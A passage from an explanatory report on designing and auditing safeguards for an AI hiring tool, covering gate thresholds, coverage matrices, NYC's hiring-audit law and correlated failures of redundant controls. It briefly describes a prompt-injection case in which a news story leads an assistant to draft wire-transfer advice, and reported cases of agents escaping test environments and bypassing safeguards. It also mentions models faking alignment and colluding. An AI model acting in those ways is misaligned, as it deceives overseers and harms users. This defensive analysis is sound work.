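"Withhold doubtful scores" still isn't enough for an engineer to build the gate. AgentSpec, a language for writing rules for AI agents that *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes, builds each rule from a trigger that starts the check, a condition to test, and an action to enforce. These parts would be enough if programs never crashed, recruiters never went on holiday and nobody ever asked afterwards what had happened. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, also requires safeguards to keep structured logs, fail safely and withstand stress tests. With a time limit and an owner as well, the specification for the gate could look like this:

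| Part | Entry for the interview system |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The transcriber finishes an interview, or a new version transcribes it again |
| Threshold | Confidence below the value that caught 90 percent of seriously faulty transcripts in the latest test of this version |
| Action | Keep the score out of every ranking and export, and put the recording in the recruiters' queue |
| Safe state on failure | If the check crashes or gives no result, the score stays out and the program sends no invitations or rejections |
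| Time limit | The check finishes before the ranking opens, and a recruiter assesses the interview within three working days |
| Owner | The head of recruitment for the threshold, and the provider's release manager for the program |
| Record | Interview, transcriber version, confidence, threshold, rule applied, time, and the recruiter who made the assessment |

The threshold entry specifies a catch rate rather than a raw confidence value because an update to the transcriber can change what a given value means. The updated transcriber might report 0.90 for audio it used to score at 0.80. A gate fixed at 0.85 would then release transcripts it used to withhold, even though nobody had changed the rule.

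If the check fails, postponing all decisions until it works again is a safer state than withholding every score, as long as the employer has left room for a delay. If a large employer has 10,000 interviews waiting, withholding the scores would leave recruiters with nearly 1,700 hours of listening at ten minutes per interview. They would rush the work or ask somebody to switch the gate off.

If the program releases the score when the three days run out, the gate will only have delayed it. The specification should therefore require the program to keep withholding the score and to alert the head of recruitment, who can add staff or move the date.

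### Where to set the threshold

Basir expresses such a gate as a formula. Let u(x) be the uncertainty about case x, roughly the reverse of confidence, and τ the threshold:

- If u(x) ≤ τ, use the model's output.
- If u(x) > τ, use human review or a safe fallback.

The formula doesn't give a value for τ. Suppose a larger employer uses the system for 10,000 interviews a year, of which 400 have seriously faulty transcripts. The gate catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 9,600. Recruiters then have 1,320 interviews to review, of which 360 have real faults and 960 are false alarms. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 220 hours a year, and 40 faulty transcripts still get through.

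Only 27 percent of the flagged interviews have a real fault. This can come as a surprise when the gate is right nine times out of ten on both kinds of transcript, but good transcripts outnumber faulty ones by 24 to 1, and a tenth of a large group is still large. With p as the share of faulty transcripts, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged interviews with a real fault is:

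pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The employer can move the threshold in either direction. The lenient and strict settings below are invented too, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Faults caught | False alarms | Sent to recruiters | Share with a real fault | Recruiters' time | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 75%, wrongly flags 3%) | 300 | 288 | 588 | 51% | 98 hours | 100 |
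| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 10%) | 360 | 960 | 1,320 | 27% | 220 hours | 40 |
| Strict (catches 97%, wrongly flags 25%) | 388 | 2,400 | 2,788 | 14% | 465 hours | 12 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting requires about two hours of recruiters' time for each extra fault caught, and moving to the next setting requires nearly nine.

These figures assume that the employer pays for the recruiters' time. If it chooses the strict setting but still budgets 220 hours, recruiters have less than five minutes for each interview, which may not be long enough to play the answers. The software would still catch 97 percent of the faults, but recruiters would have more interviews than they could assess properly, and some of the faults it caught would lead to bad decisions anyway.

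Moving the threshold reduces one burden but increases the other, whereas a better signal can reduce both. If the provider halved the false-alarm rate at the middle setting to 5 percent, recruiters would get 840 interviews instead of 1,320 and the gate would catch just as many faults. If a better transcriber halved the number of faulty transcripts to 200, half as many would get through, but recruiters' time would fall only from 220 to 193 hours because they spend most of it on false alarms.

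### Evidence from real use

The 90 percent in this example is invented, and few real figures exist to replace it. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the real uses of general-purpose AI, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. One reason, according to their November 2025 update, is that models and products change so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions. Developers also use some methods much more than others. They train nearly all leading models to resist attacks, but have made little use of mathematical proofs of a model's safety in products.

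The clearest numbers come from developers' own tests of deliberate attacks. Among models released up to mid-2025, the success rate of one common type of attack had been falling, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. We can infer little about the interview gate from these tests, because a faulty transcript is usually an accident and most applicants aren't attacking anything. Wu and Gong's study is closer to the employer's situation because its users were also cooperative, but its cases were constructed.

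Newer assessments are more pessimistic but no more precise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the UN published in July 2026, warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The British MPs reached a similar view of the most advanced models in November, citing incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. Both are judgements about the direction of the whole field. They give good reason not to assume that a control that worked on last year's model will work on this year's, but neither provides a catch rate that an employer could use in its risk assessment.

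Bengio and colleagues also warn that stronger safeguards can make a system less useful. For example, the strict setting sends more than a quarter of the interviews back to people. The employer needs its own figures to judge whether that is worthwhile, and these are hard to get. At the middle setting, the gate lets through 8,680 interviews, 40 of which have faulty transcripts. If recruiters spent 83 hours checking a random sample of 500 of them, they would find two or three faulty transcripts on average, and about one time in ten they would find none.

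## Coverage: whether every hazard meets a control

Suppose an employer lists only two hazards, faulty transcripts and rejection emails that go out before anyone has decided. If it has ten controls on the first and none on the second, it has plenty of redundancy but only 50 percent coverage. An eleventh control on transcripts wouldn't raise its coverage. It's easy to add redundancy and neglect coverage, because the staff who already work on transcripts know how to build another check on them.

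### A matrix for the interview system

A table with a row for each hazard and a column for each layer makes gaps easier to see. This one lists five hazards, but a method such as STPA would find more.

| Hazard | Law | Human oversight | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system ranks an applicant on a transcript that misstates their answer | Contract requires an accent test for every release | Recruiters assess withheld interviews and check a sample of the rest | Gate withholds doubtful scores |
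| The email program rejects an applicant before a recruiter has decided | Contract forbids automatic rejections | Recruiter records each decision | Program sends nothing without a recorded decision |
| The scoring model gives points for something irrelevant to the job, such as long sentences | None | Hiring manager scores a sample of answers and compares | None |
| An applicant with a disability cannot use the recording page | Duty to make reasonable adjustments | Applicants can email to ask for another format | None |
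| The system scores applicants against the criteria for a different job | None | None | None |

The hazard in the last row has no control. A recruiter could create it by copying an old vacancy and forgetting to change the criteria, and the existing controls would all keep working normally. A simple fix would be a page that shows the hiring manager the criteria and accepts no recordings until the manager confirms them.

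The first row has overlapping controls in all three layers. The fourth row has two entries, a legal duty and an email address, but neither would work as a control if the address belonged to a recruiter who left in the spring. Somebody at the employer has to carry out the legal duty, and the only arrangement for doing so would be a mailbox that nobody reads. The employer's actual coverage would then be 60 percent, rather than the 80 percent it has on paper.

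An empty cell isn't necessarily a fault. The third hazard has only one control, and if that control works, the hazard is covered. An employer that tried to fill all 15 cells would probably spend money on weak controls. The percentage counts every hazard equally, so the one uncovered hazard could be the worst on the list.

### Tracing in both directions

Tracing means keeping a record that links each requirement to the controls that carry it out, and each control to the reason it exists. Following the links from requirements to controls reveals gaps. For example, the requirement "only a recruiter may reject an applicant" links to the check in the email program, and then to the log of emails it blocked. If a requirement's links don't lead to something that somebody built or does, the requirement has no control.

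Tracing controls back to hazards can reveal controls that nobody can explain. Suppose the program sends every answer shorter than 20 seconds to a recruiter, and no one remembers why. The rule may be left over from an old transcriber that failed on short recordings, and now waste recruiters' time. Or it may be the only control on recordings that cut off early. Without a record of the reason, the provider can't safely delete the rule or justify keeping it.

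Published lists of controls often don't link each control to a hazard. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 controls from 13 well-known frameworks. Seven of the frameworks explicitly link their controls to risks, two do so implicitly, and four don't do it at all. Those four contributed only 71 of the 831 controls, but a company that uses one of the 71 has to work out for itself which hazard the control is for.

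Tracing also helps when a control fails, because it shows what the failure puts at risk. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a scheme in which each control carries identifiers for everything above it. In its example, a lender's test finds that one group's approval rate is 65 percent of another's. This is a disparate impact ratio of 0.65, below the threshold of 0.80. An engineer can follow the identifiers from the failed test to the measure that should have prevented the problem (reweighting the data by group), and then to the risk of gender discrimination, the objective of non-discriminatory lending, and the policy behind it.

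*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) requires the record of each decision to identify the version of the rule that produced it, and requires that version to be traceable to a preserved text and a responsible authority. Suppose the gate releases a score in March under version 7 of its rule, and the provider overwrites that version before the applicant complains in June. Nobody can then tell whether the program failed to follow the rule or the rule was too lax.

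A complete set of links can still be wrong. When Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested their tool for drafting requirements, five of the 18 requirements sampled for the hiring system named program files, but no expert opened those files. An auditor could see that a requirement links to a file without learning whether the code in it meets the requirement.

### Where gaps hide

Some gaps don't show up in a table of hazards and layers, because a control can fill a cell and still miss a stage of the system's life, a group of people or a type of response.

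None of the controls on faulty transcripts applies to the choice of training recordings, because they all act after the provider has trained the transcriber. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI lifecycle stages* found a similar pattern in AI governance documents, which mention risks most often at deployment and operation rather than at data collection. The pattern may not hold elsewhere, because the roughly 1,000 documents are mostly US government texts. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* also reports that the language model that classified the documents tended to overstate their coverage.

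A lifecycle stage that no provision covers is easy to overlook because the rules are not organised by stage. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) explains that NIST's AI risk framework is organised by function, the AI Act by risk and role, and ISO/IEC 42001 by management cycle. A provider that uses all three has to assign each provision to the stage where the work happens before it can see which stages have none.

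An average catch rate can hide a group that a control barely protects. In the earlier example with 10,000 interviews, the gate caught 360 of 400 faulty transcripts, or 90 percent. Suppose 40 of the 400 came from one accent group and the gate caught only 12 of those, or 30 percent. It would then have caught 348 of the other 360, or 97 percent.

Gaps also arise between organisations. The provider may assume that the employer checks the scoring criteria for each job, while the employer assumes that the provider has tested its templates. Naming the responsible organisation alongside the control in each cell would expose these gaps.

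The last check for gaps looks at what the controls do. No control in the interview matrix gets a wrongly rejected applicant reconsidered, so the matrix has no repair controls. These are scarce in published frameworks too. Of the 831 controls that Saeri and colleagues collected, 127 concern testing and auditing, but only 19 give users ways to report problems, get explanations or seek redress. Eight of the 13 frameworks have no such controls for users. Saeri and colleagues caution that a control's frequency doesn't show its importance or how widely companies use it. Their sources also focus on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who deal less directly with individual applicants than an employer does.

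### Matrices for a whole field

Kumar and Jha use a matrix to find gaps in AI oversight as a whole. Its five rows are technical parts of an oversight system, which they call layers:

- legibility, which lets people see what the system did and why
- specification, which puts human intentions into rules that software can check
- mediation, which places a barrier between the system and the things it can affect
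- evaluation, which tests whether the system behaves as intended
- escalation, which brings in a person when something goes wrong

The six columns are concerns: alignment, robustness, adversarial defence, security, governance and accountability. Kumar and Jha find the specification row the least developed. Four of its six cells have no widely adopted method, and the other two, alignment and security, have competing methods that are incompatible.

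An invented case based on documented attacks illustrates how a hazard can lack a control. A financial firm's AI assistant summarises news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, the assistant drafts an email advising a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. The logs recorded the assistant's reasoning, its permissions allowed only drafting, and a later review caught the problem. But nobody had written a rule allowing the assistant to use news in summaries and forbidding it to turn news into advice to act.

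The diagnosis is plausible, given how hard it was to turn "fair" into a test for the interview system, but the evidence for it is thin. Kumar and Jha base it on their own reading of existing systems and leave a structured survey to a later paper. They are also building a specification tool, so they have some interest in the result. Their cells contain types of method, not hazards, so a company could have something in all 30 cells and still score applicants against the criteria for the wrong job.

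*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out 25 criteria for evaluating governments' AI policies, in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, users' rights, and economic and social effects. Evaluators collect a country's official AI policies up to a fixed date, score each part of a criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), and cite the provision behind each score. The framework reports a score for each category as well as the average. The average alone can hide a weak category, since a country with 5 in four categories and 1 in users' rights would average 4.2.

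Prabhakar and colleagues haven't yet scored any country's full set of policies. They give examples only of the score for legal force, where the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would get 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework would get 2. The scores are based on what the policies say, so a well-drafted law could score highly even if nobody enforced it.

The framework's evaluators give a 1 only if a proper search finds no provision. Without such a search, they mark the item "not scorable". The employer's matrix should make the same distinction, using "none" if somebody has looked for a control and not found one, and "unknown" if nobody has looked.

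### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* shows how a legal control can appear to cover a hazard but reach few cases of it. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or gives them high scores.

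The difficulty is deciding which tools the law covers. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretionary decisions. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, and the law offers no formal way to challenge their decision.

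Suppose two employers use the same hiring software. One gives the interview score 40 percent of the weight and the CV and references 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The other weights the three equally and doesn't need one, even though its applicants face the same transcriber and scoring model. If the second employer's recruiters read only the top of the ranked list, the tool would arguably fall under the law again, but nobody outside the company can see whether they do.

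In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. Only 18 employers had published audit reports, 13 had published notices, and 11 had published both. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, of which 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the 95 percent of employers without a report broke the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance". An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be keeping an unfavourable report private. The sample included only employers connected with one university's graduates and leading internship providers, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

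In the published audits, only nine of 386 ratios between groups fell below 0.8, the level that US practice treats as a sign of possible discrimination. But employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. The law doesn't require them to fix the tool, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue under other discrimination laws. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it.

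The law also has each of the gaps that a simple matrix would not show. It requires an audit once a tool is in use, but no check on the data before training. The audits don't test for discrimination by age or disability, and the published reports left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups, most of them indigenous, were too small. The duties fall on employers, although vendors usually hold the model and training data that an auditor would need. The law also requires employers to detect disparities but not to correct them.

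The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Three quarters of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

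Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. The 17 potential violations therefore come from employers that had at least tried to comply. The review did not examine employers that had published nothing, where the larger gap probably lies.

The city agreed to ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and to one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations proactively. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have had little evidence either way, because most test calls were misrouted and it did little proactive searching. Accounts of its powers also differ. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, while the comptroller,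 according to Timko and Schmidt, found that the law allows proactive enforcement and the city rarely uses it.

A clearer definition would close part of the gap. The AI Act's category depends more on a system's purpose, such as evaluating job candidates, so employers would find it harder to avoid coverage by changing how much weight they give a score. New York could also require employers to file a short statement naming each tool that scores or ranks candidates and explaining why they think the law doesn't cover it. Officials could then check a sample of the explanations, which they can't do while an employer's decision leaves no public record.

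### What a full matrix can still miss

Critics can fairly object that a full matrix does not show how strong each control is. If the interview provider replaced its gate with a warning on the ranking page that transcripts may contain errors, the matrix would still show a control in every layer.

Government documents have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents. For each of 24 AI risks, it counts how many documents mention the risk and how many of those describe clear measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph.

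| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 (43%) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 (38%) |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 (29%) |

For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it give detailed measures. More documents mention security than any other risk, but only a small share of those give detailed measures. The risks may still be regulated, because the collection typically leaves out general laws, such as those against employment discrimination, and some texts may be brief on purpose to keep the rules flexible. But counting mentions would greatly overstate how much guidance an engineer gets. Detailed measures may also be ineffective, so even the right-hand column is weak evidence of how strong they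 are.

The employer can partly meet the objection by giving each entry one of four grades: no control, documented, in operation, or tested with a measured result. The abandoned mailbox would be "documented". The gate would be "tested", with its catch rate for each accent group listed beside the grade. A warning notice could be graded no higher than "in operation" until somebody measured whether recruiters act on it.

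Grades don't help with a hazard that isn't on the list. A recruiter might paste transcripts into a public chatbot for quick summaries, and if nobody else knows, the matrix will have no row for it. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) calls such undeclared uses "shadow AI" and proposes software that finds them automatically from the records AI systems produce while running, instead of relying on staff to declare them. This would catch a system connected to the company's monitoring tools, but not a recruiter using a chatbot on their own phone. Even after the software finds a system, somebody still has to identify its hazards.

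New York City has had this problem with its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a separate state audit that raised concerns about the city's reliance on its agencies to report what AI they use. The city's spokesperson replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That number shows that agencies are reporting more tools, but not how many they leave out.

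Two teams can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by making separate lists, without consulting each other, and comparing them. Suppose the first team finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first list. The second team has then found 60 percent of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60 percent of all hazards, there are 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing.

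The estimate is probably too low if the teams think alike. Two groups of engineers would both find the transcription errors and might both overlook the applicant who can't use the recording page. At least one team should therefore include people who have a different view of the system, such as a recruiter, a disability adviser and somebody who has applied for a job through it. Complaints can add hazards to the list, provided they reach the person who keeps it. The employer can check whether they do by sending a few test complaints, as the comptroller's staff did.

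## Redundancy: when a second control adds protection

Once every hazard on the employer's list has a working control, the employer can decide which hazards should have a second one. At the larger employer with 10,000 interviews a year, the gate catches 90 percent of the 400 seriously faulty transcripts and lets 40 through. A second control that also catches 90 percent might stop nearly all of those 40 or none of them, depending on whether it misses the same ones.

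### The multiplication argument

Safety engineers call the use of several controls against one hazard "defence in depth". The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Every control fails sometimes.
2. Harm occurs only if all the controls fail on the same case.
3. The controls fail independently, so one control's failure makes another's no more likely.
4. The chance of harm is therefore the product of the controls' miss rates.

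*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that how much protection extra controls add depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. If ten controls each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together one time in ten, as often as any one of them alone. In that case, a single control that fails one time in a hundred would be safer than all ten combined.

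Every control fails sometimes, and how controls are connected determines whether all of them must fail before harm occurs. The gate and the recruiter who assesses withheld interviews are two parts of one control, because the recruiter sees only what the gate withholds and a failure by either lets a fault through. If the gate catches 90 percent of the 400 faults and recruiters correct 90 percent of those, 324 get corrected and 76 get through. A recruiter who listens to interviews that the gate has released is a second control, because they can catch faults the gate missed.

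That leaves independence, which is the weakest part of the argument and the hardest to check.

### Measuring how far two controls fail together

For two controls with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss the same case is:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is what the multiplication argument predicts. The rest is a correction for correlation, which φ (phi) measures. It is 0 if the controls miss cases independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. It is negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose the larger employer adds a second control that, like the gate, misses 10 percent of the faulty transcripts:

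| φ | Share that both miss | Faults that get through, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 11 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 18 |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 29 |
| 1 | 10% | 40 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second control stops 22 of the 40 faults that the gate misses. It may well be worth adding, but a transcriber that produced half as many faulty transcripts would prevent almost as many faults.

Reliability engineers usually use a different measure, the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes it as the probability that a common cause also disables the other channels. Suppose a fifth of the gate's 40 misses have a cause that would defeat any similar check, and the remaining misses are independent. Two such checks would let through about 11 faults, and three would let through about 8. Ten would still let through 8, because adding checks does not remove the shared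 cause.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provides real data for the calculation, because the classifier and the testers judged the same dangerous commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the testers had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They stopped 6, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The classifier alone missed 11.0 percent of the commands, and the two controls together missed 10.4 percent.

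The correlation, φ, is only about 0.09, but this is not negligible, because the miss rates are so different that φ can't exceed about 0.14 here. The testers stopped 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it let through, where they were needed most. A likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both software and people.

The testers added so little mainly because they missed 86 percent of cases, rather than because of correlation. A control with that miss rate can't add much to any set of controls. Even with full independence, the joint miss rate would have been 9.5 percent.

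Anthropic did not run the two controls in series, so these figures don't show how a person would perform behind a working classifier. A person who saw fewer prompts might do better. If they matched the testers' overall rate early in a session and stopped 17 percent of what the classifier let through, 96 dangerous commands would get past both controls instead of 110. They might also do worse if they assumed the classifier had already caught anything serious.

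### Why separate work fails in the same places

The classic evidence on independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The computer runs all the versions and follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

Knight and Leveson ran a large test of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more.

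Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Programs from both universities shared the same faults, so the students had apparently made the same mistakes without copying from each other. For example, if three points lie on a straight line, the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

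Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, using programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the multiplication argument predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

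Using a different company's agent often made no difference. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, both programs failed exactly the same tests.

Voting still helped. Groups of three programs that followed the majority failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one bad version, which two better programs could outvote. Voting could not correct mistakes that the majority shared, so the worst groups still failed on 419 tests. Redundancy seems to work well against a fault that only one control has, but much less well against one caused by the difficulty of the task.

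Two controls can fail together even if they share nothing except the cases they face. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the explanation, which the statisticians Eckhardt and Lee proposed for software in the 1980s. Some cases are hard for everyone. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that each control misses case x, and the two are independent on any given case, then:

P(both miss) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

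The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one control are also hard for the other. Suppose 320 of the 400 faulty transcripts come from clear recordings and 80 from recordings that are hard to understand. Each control misses 2 percent of the faults in the clear recordings and 42 percent in the hard ones, or 10 percent overall. Together, the two controls would miss about 14 faults instead of the 4 that multiplying the averages predicts.

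Nearly all of those 14 come from the hard recordings. About 18 percent of the faults in hard recordings get past both controls, compared with 0.04 percent of the faults in clear ones. So if an accent makes speech hard for both controls, a second control can greatly improve the overall figures while leaving speakers with that accent poorly protected. As with the gate alone, the employer should measure how many faults get through for each accent group, here counting those that both controls miss.

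Two controls that are weak on different cases can together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent, as Littlewood and Miller showed in later work that Ghanem summarises. Suppose half of the faults come from background noise and half from short words that the transcriber dropped from clear audio. One control misses 2 percent of the noise faults and 18 percent of the dropped words, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10 percent of faults overall, but only 0.36 percent get past both, or one or two in 400.

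This is a reason to pair the interview system's gate with applicants' own corrections instead of a second gate. The gate is likely to flag noisy audio, while applicants are likely to notice a missing "not". Evidence from AI agents also supports combining different kinds of control. When Yang measured stacked checks on agents' actions, two AI judges gave far less protection than two independent layers would, while a fixed rule plus a judge gave about as much as two.

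An employer can test for correlation by giving both controls the same planted faulty transcripts and counting how many both miss. This works only for fairly common failures. Even with no joint misses in 300 planted cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and nobody could run enough tests to support a figure like one in ten billion. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made this point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

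### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai examine the same problem in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. They compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's cost in money or performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
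- Models learn early in development to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes, out of seven |
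|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training rewards what they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| AI debate | Two AIs argue and a human judge picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
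| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest techniques to adopt, but they share five failure modes, so a developer that used all three would get much less than three times the protection of one. Debate and representation engineering would make a better pair because they share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Whether developers can combine them in practice is an open question.

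Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it is based on reasoning rather than measurement. It can't provide a value for φ, because two techniques may be vulnerable to the same condition without both failing whenever it occurs. Some of the ratings are also debatable. For instance, Dung and Mai's table rates iterated amplification as not vulnerable to pretended alignment or collusion, although they write that the AIs involved may be prone to both.

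Its most useful result for other kinds of control is probably that the techniques developers can most easily afford work in similar ways and so have similar weaknesses. The same could happen to the interview provider, for which the cheapest second control would be another copy of the gate with a different threshold. Together, the two gates would catch only what a single gate with the stricter threshold would catch.

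### What law, people and software can share

Controls in different layers work in very different ways, so they ought to fail less often for the same reason. A contract doesn't mishear an accent, and a program doesn't get tired. But somebody writes the contract, trains the recruiters and sets up the program, and one mistake or one pressure can affect all three. These are some of the ways in which that could happen in the interview system:

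| Shared cause | Law | Human oversight | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong requirement | Contract limits the number of wrong words | Checklist asks recruiters to count wrong words | Gate estimates the number of wrong words |
| One supplier | Provider writes the test report | Provider trains the recruiters | Provider builds the gate |
| One data source | Accent test uses a public speech collection | Recruiters practise on recordings from the same collection | Provider trains the transcriber and the gate on it |
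| One commercial pressure | Employer accepts the test report unread so that hiring can start on time | Manager cuts the review time from 15 minutes to three | Manager relaxes the gate's threshold to shorten the queue |

If the requirement is wrong, harm can occur even when every control works as intended. In the first row, all three controls count wrong words, so a transcript with a single missing "not" scores well on each. Ghanem notes that errors in a specification pass every check that compares the product with the specification. More checks of that kind would therefore not help. Someone has to compare the requirement with what applicants need, and complaints from applicants are valuable because they don't depend on the employer's definition of an error.

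Buying the second control from another company helps less than one might expect. Standards for independent verification cover whether the checker has separate technical staff, management and funding. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, or use models trained on the same public data. The employer should ask both suppliers which models and recordings they use. If they won't say, the test with planted transcripts can still show whether their products miss the same faults.

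Commercial pressure may be the hardest shared cause of failure to deal with, because it can weaken controls that have no technical connection. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, including lost performance. The more a developer has to give up, the stronger the incentive to neglect safety. In a busy hiring round, one manager with a deadline could shorten the reviews, relax the threshold and skip the test report. Giving the head of recruitment, the provider and the staff representative separate authority over these decisions would help, because no one person could then loosen all three controls. Minimum requirements in law or in the contract can also limit what a manager may change.

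Ghanem notes that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 35 before playing an interview may listen for reasons to justify that score. The recruiters who assess withheld interviews therefore don't see the software's score.

The marks on doubtful words create a harder problem, because they draw recruiters' attention away from errors the software did not mark as doubtful. A reasonable compromise is to show the marks in most reviews and hide them in a random sample. Comparing the two groups would show how many more errors recruiters find without the marks.

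### Can another control make a system less safe?

Some critics argue that redundancy can cause accidents as well as waste money. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small local problem quickly grew into a crisis. He argued that in some systems, many parts interact in unexpected ways and events move too fast for anyone to intervene. A backup adds parts and interactions, so it can cause some accidents while preventing others. It also encourages people to take more risks. Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

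The interview system could easily develop a small problem of this kind. Suppose applicants correct their own transcripts, and a separate control transcribes every interview again whenever the provider releases a better version of the transcription software. The new transcript would overwrite the applicant's correction, and the "not" that the applicant had restored would be lost again, even though both controls had worked as designed.

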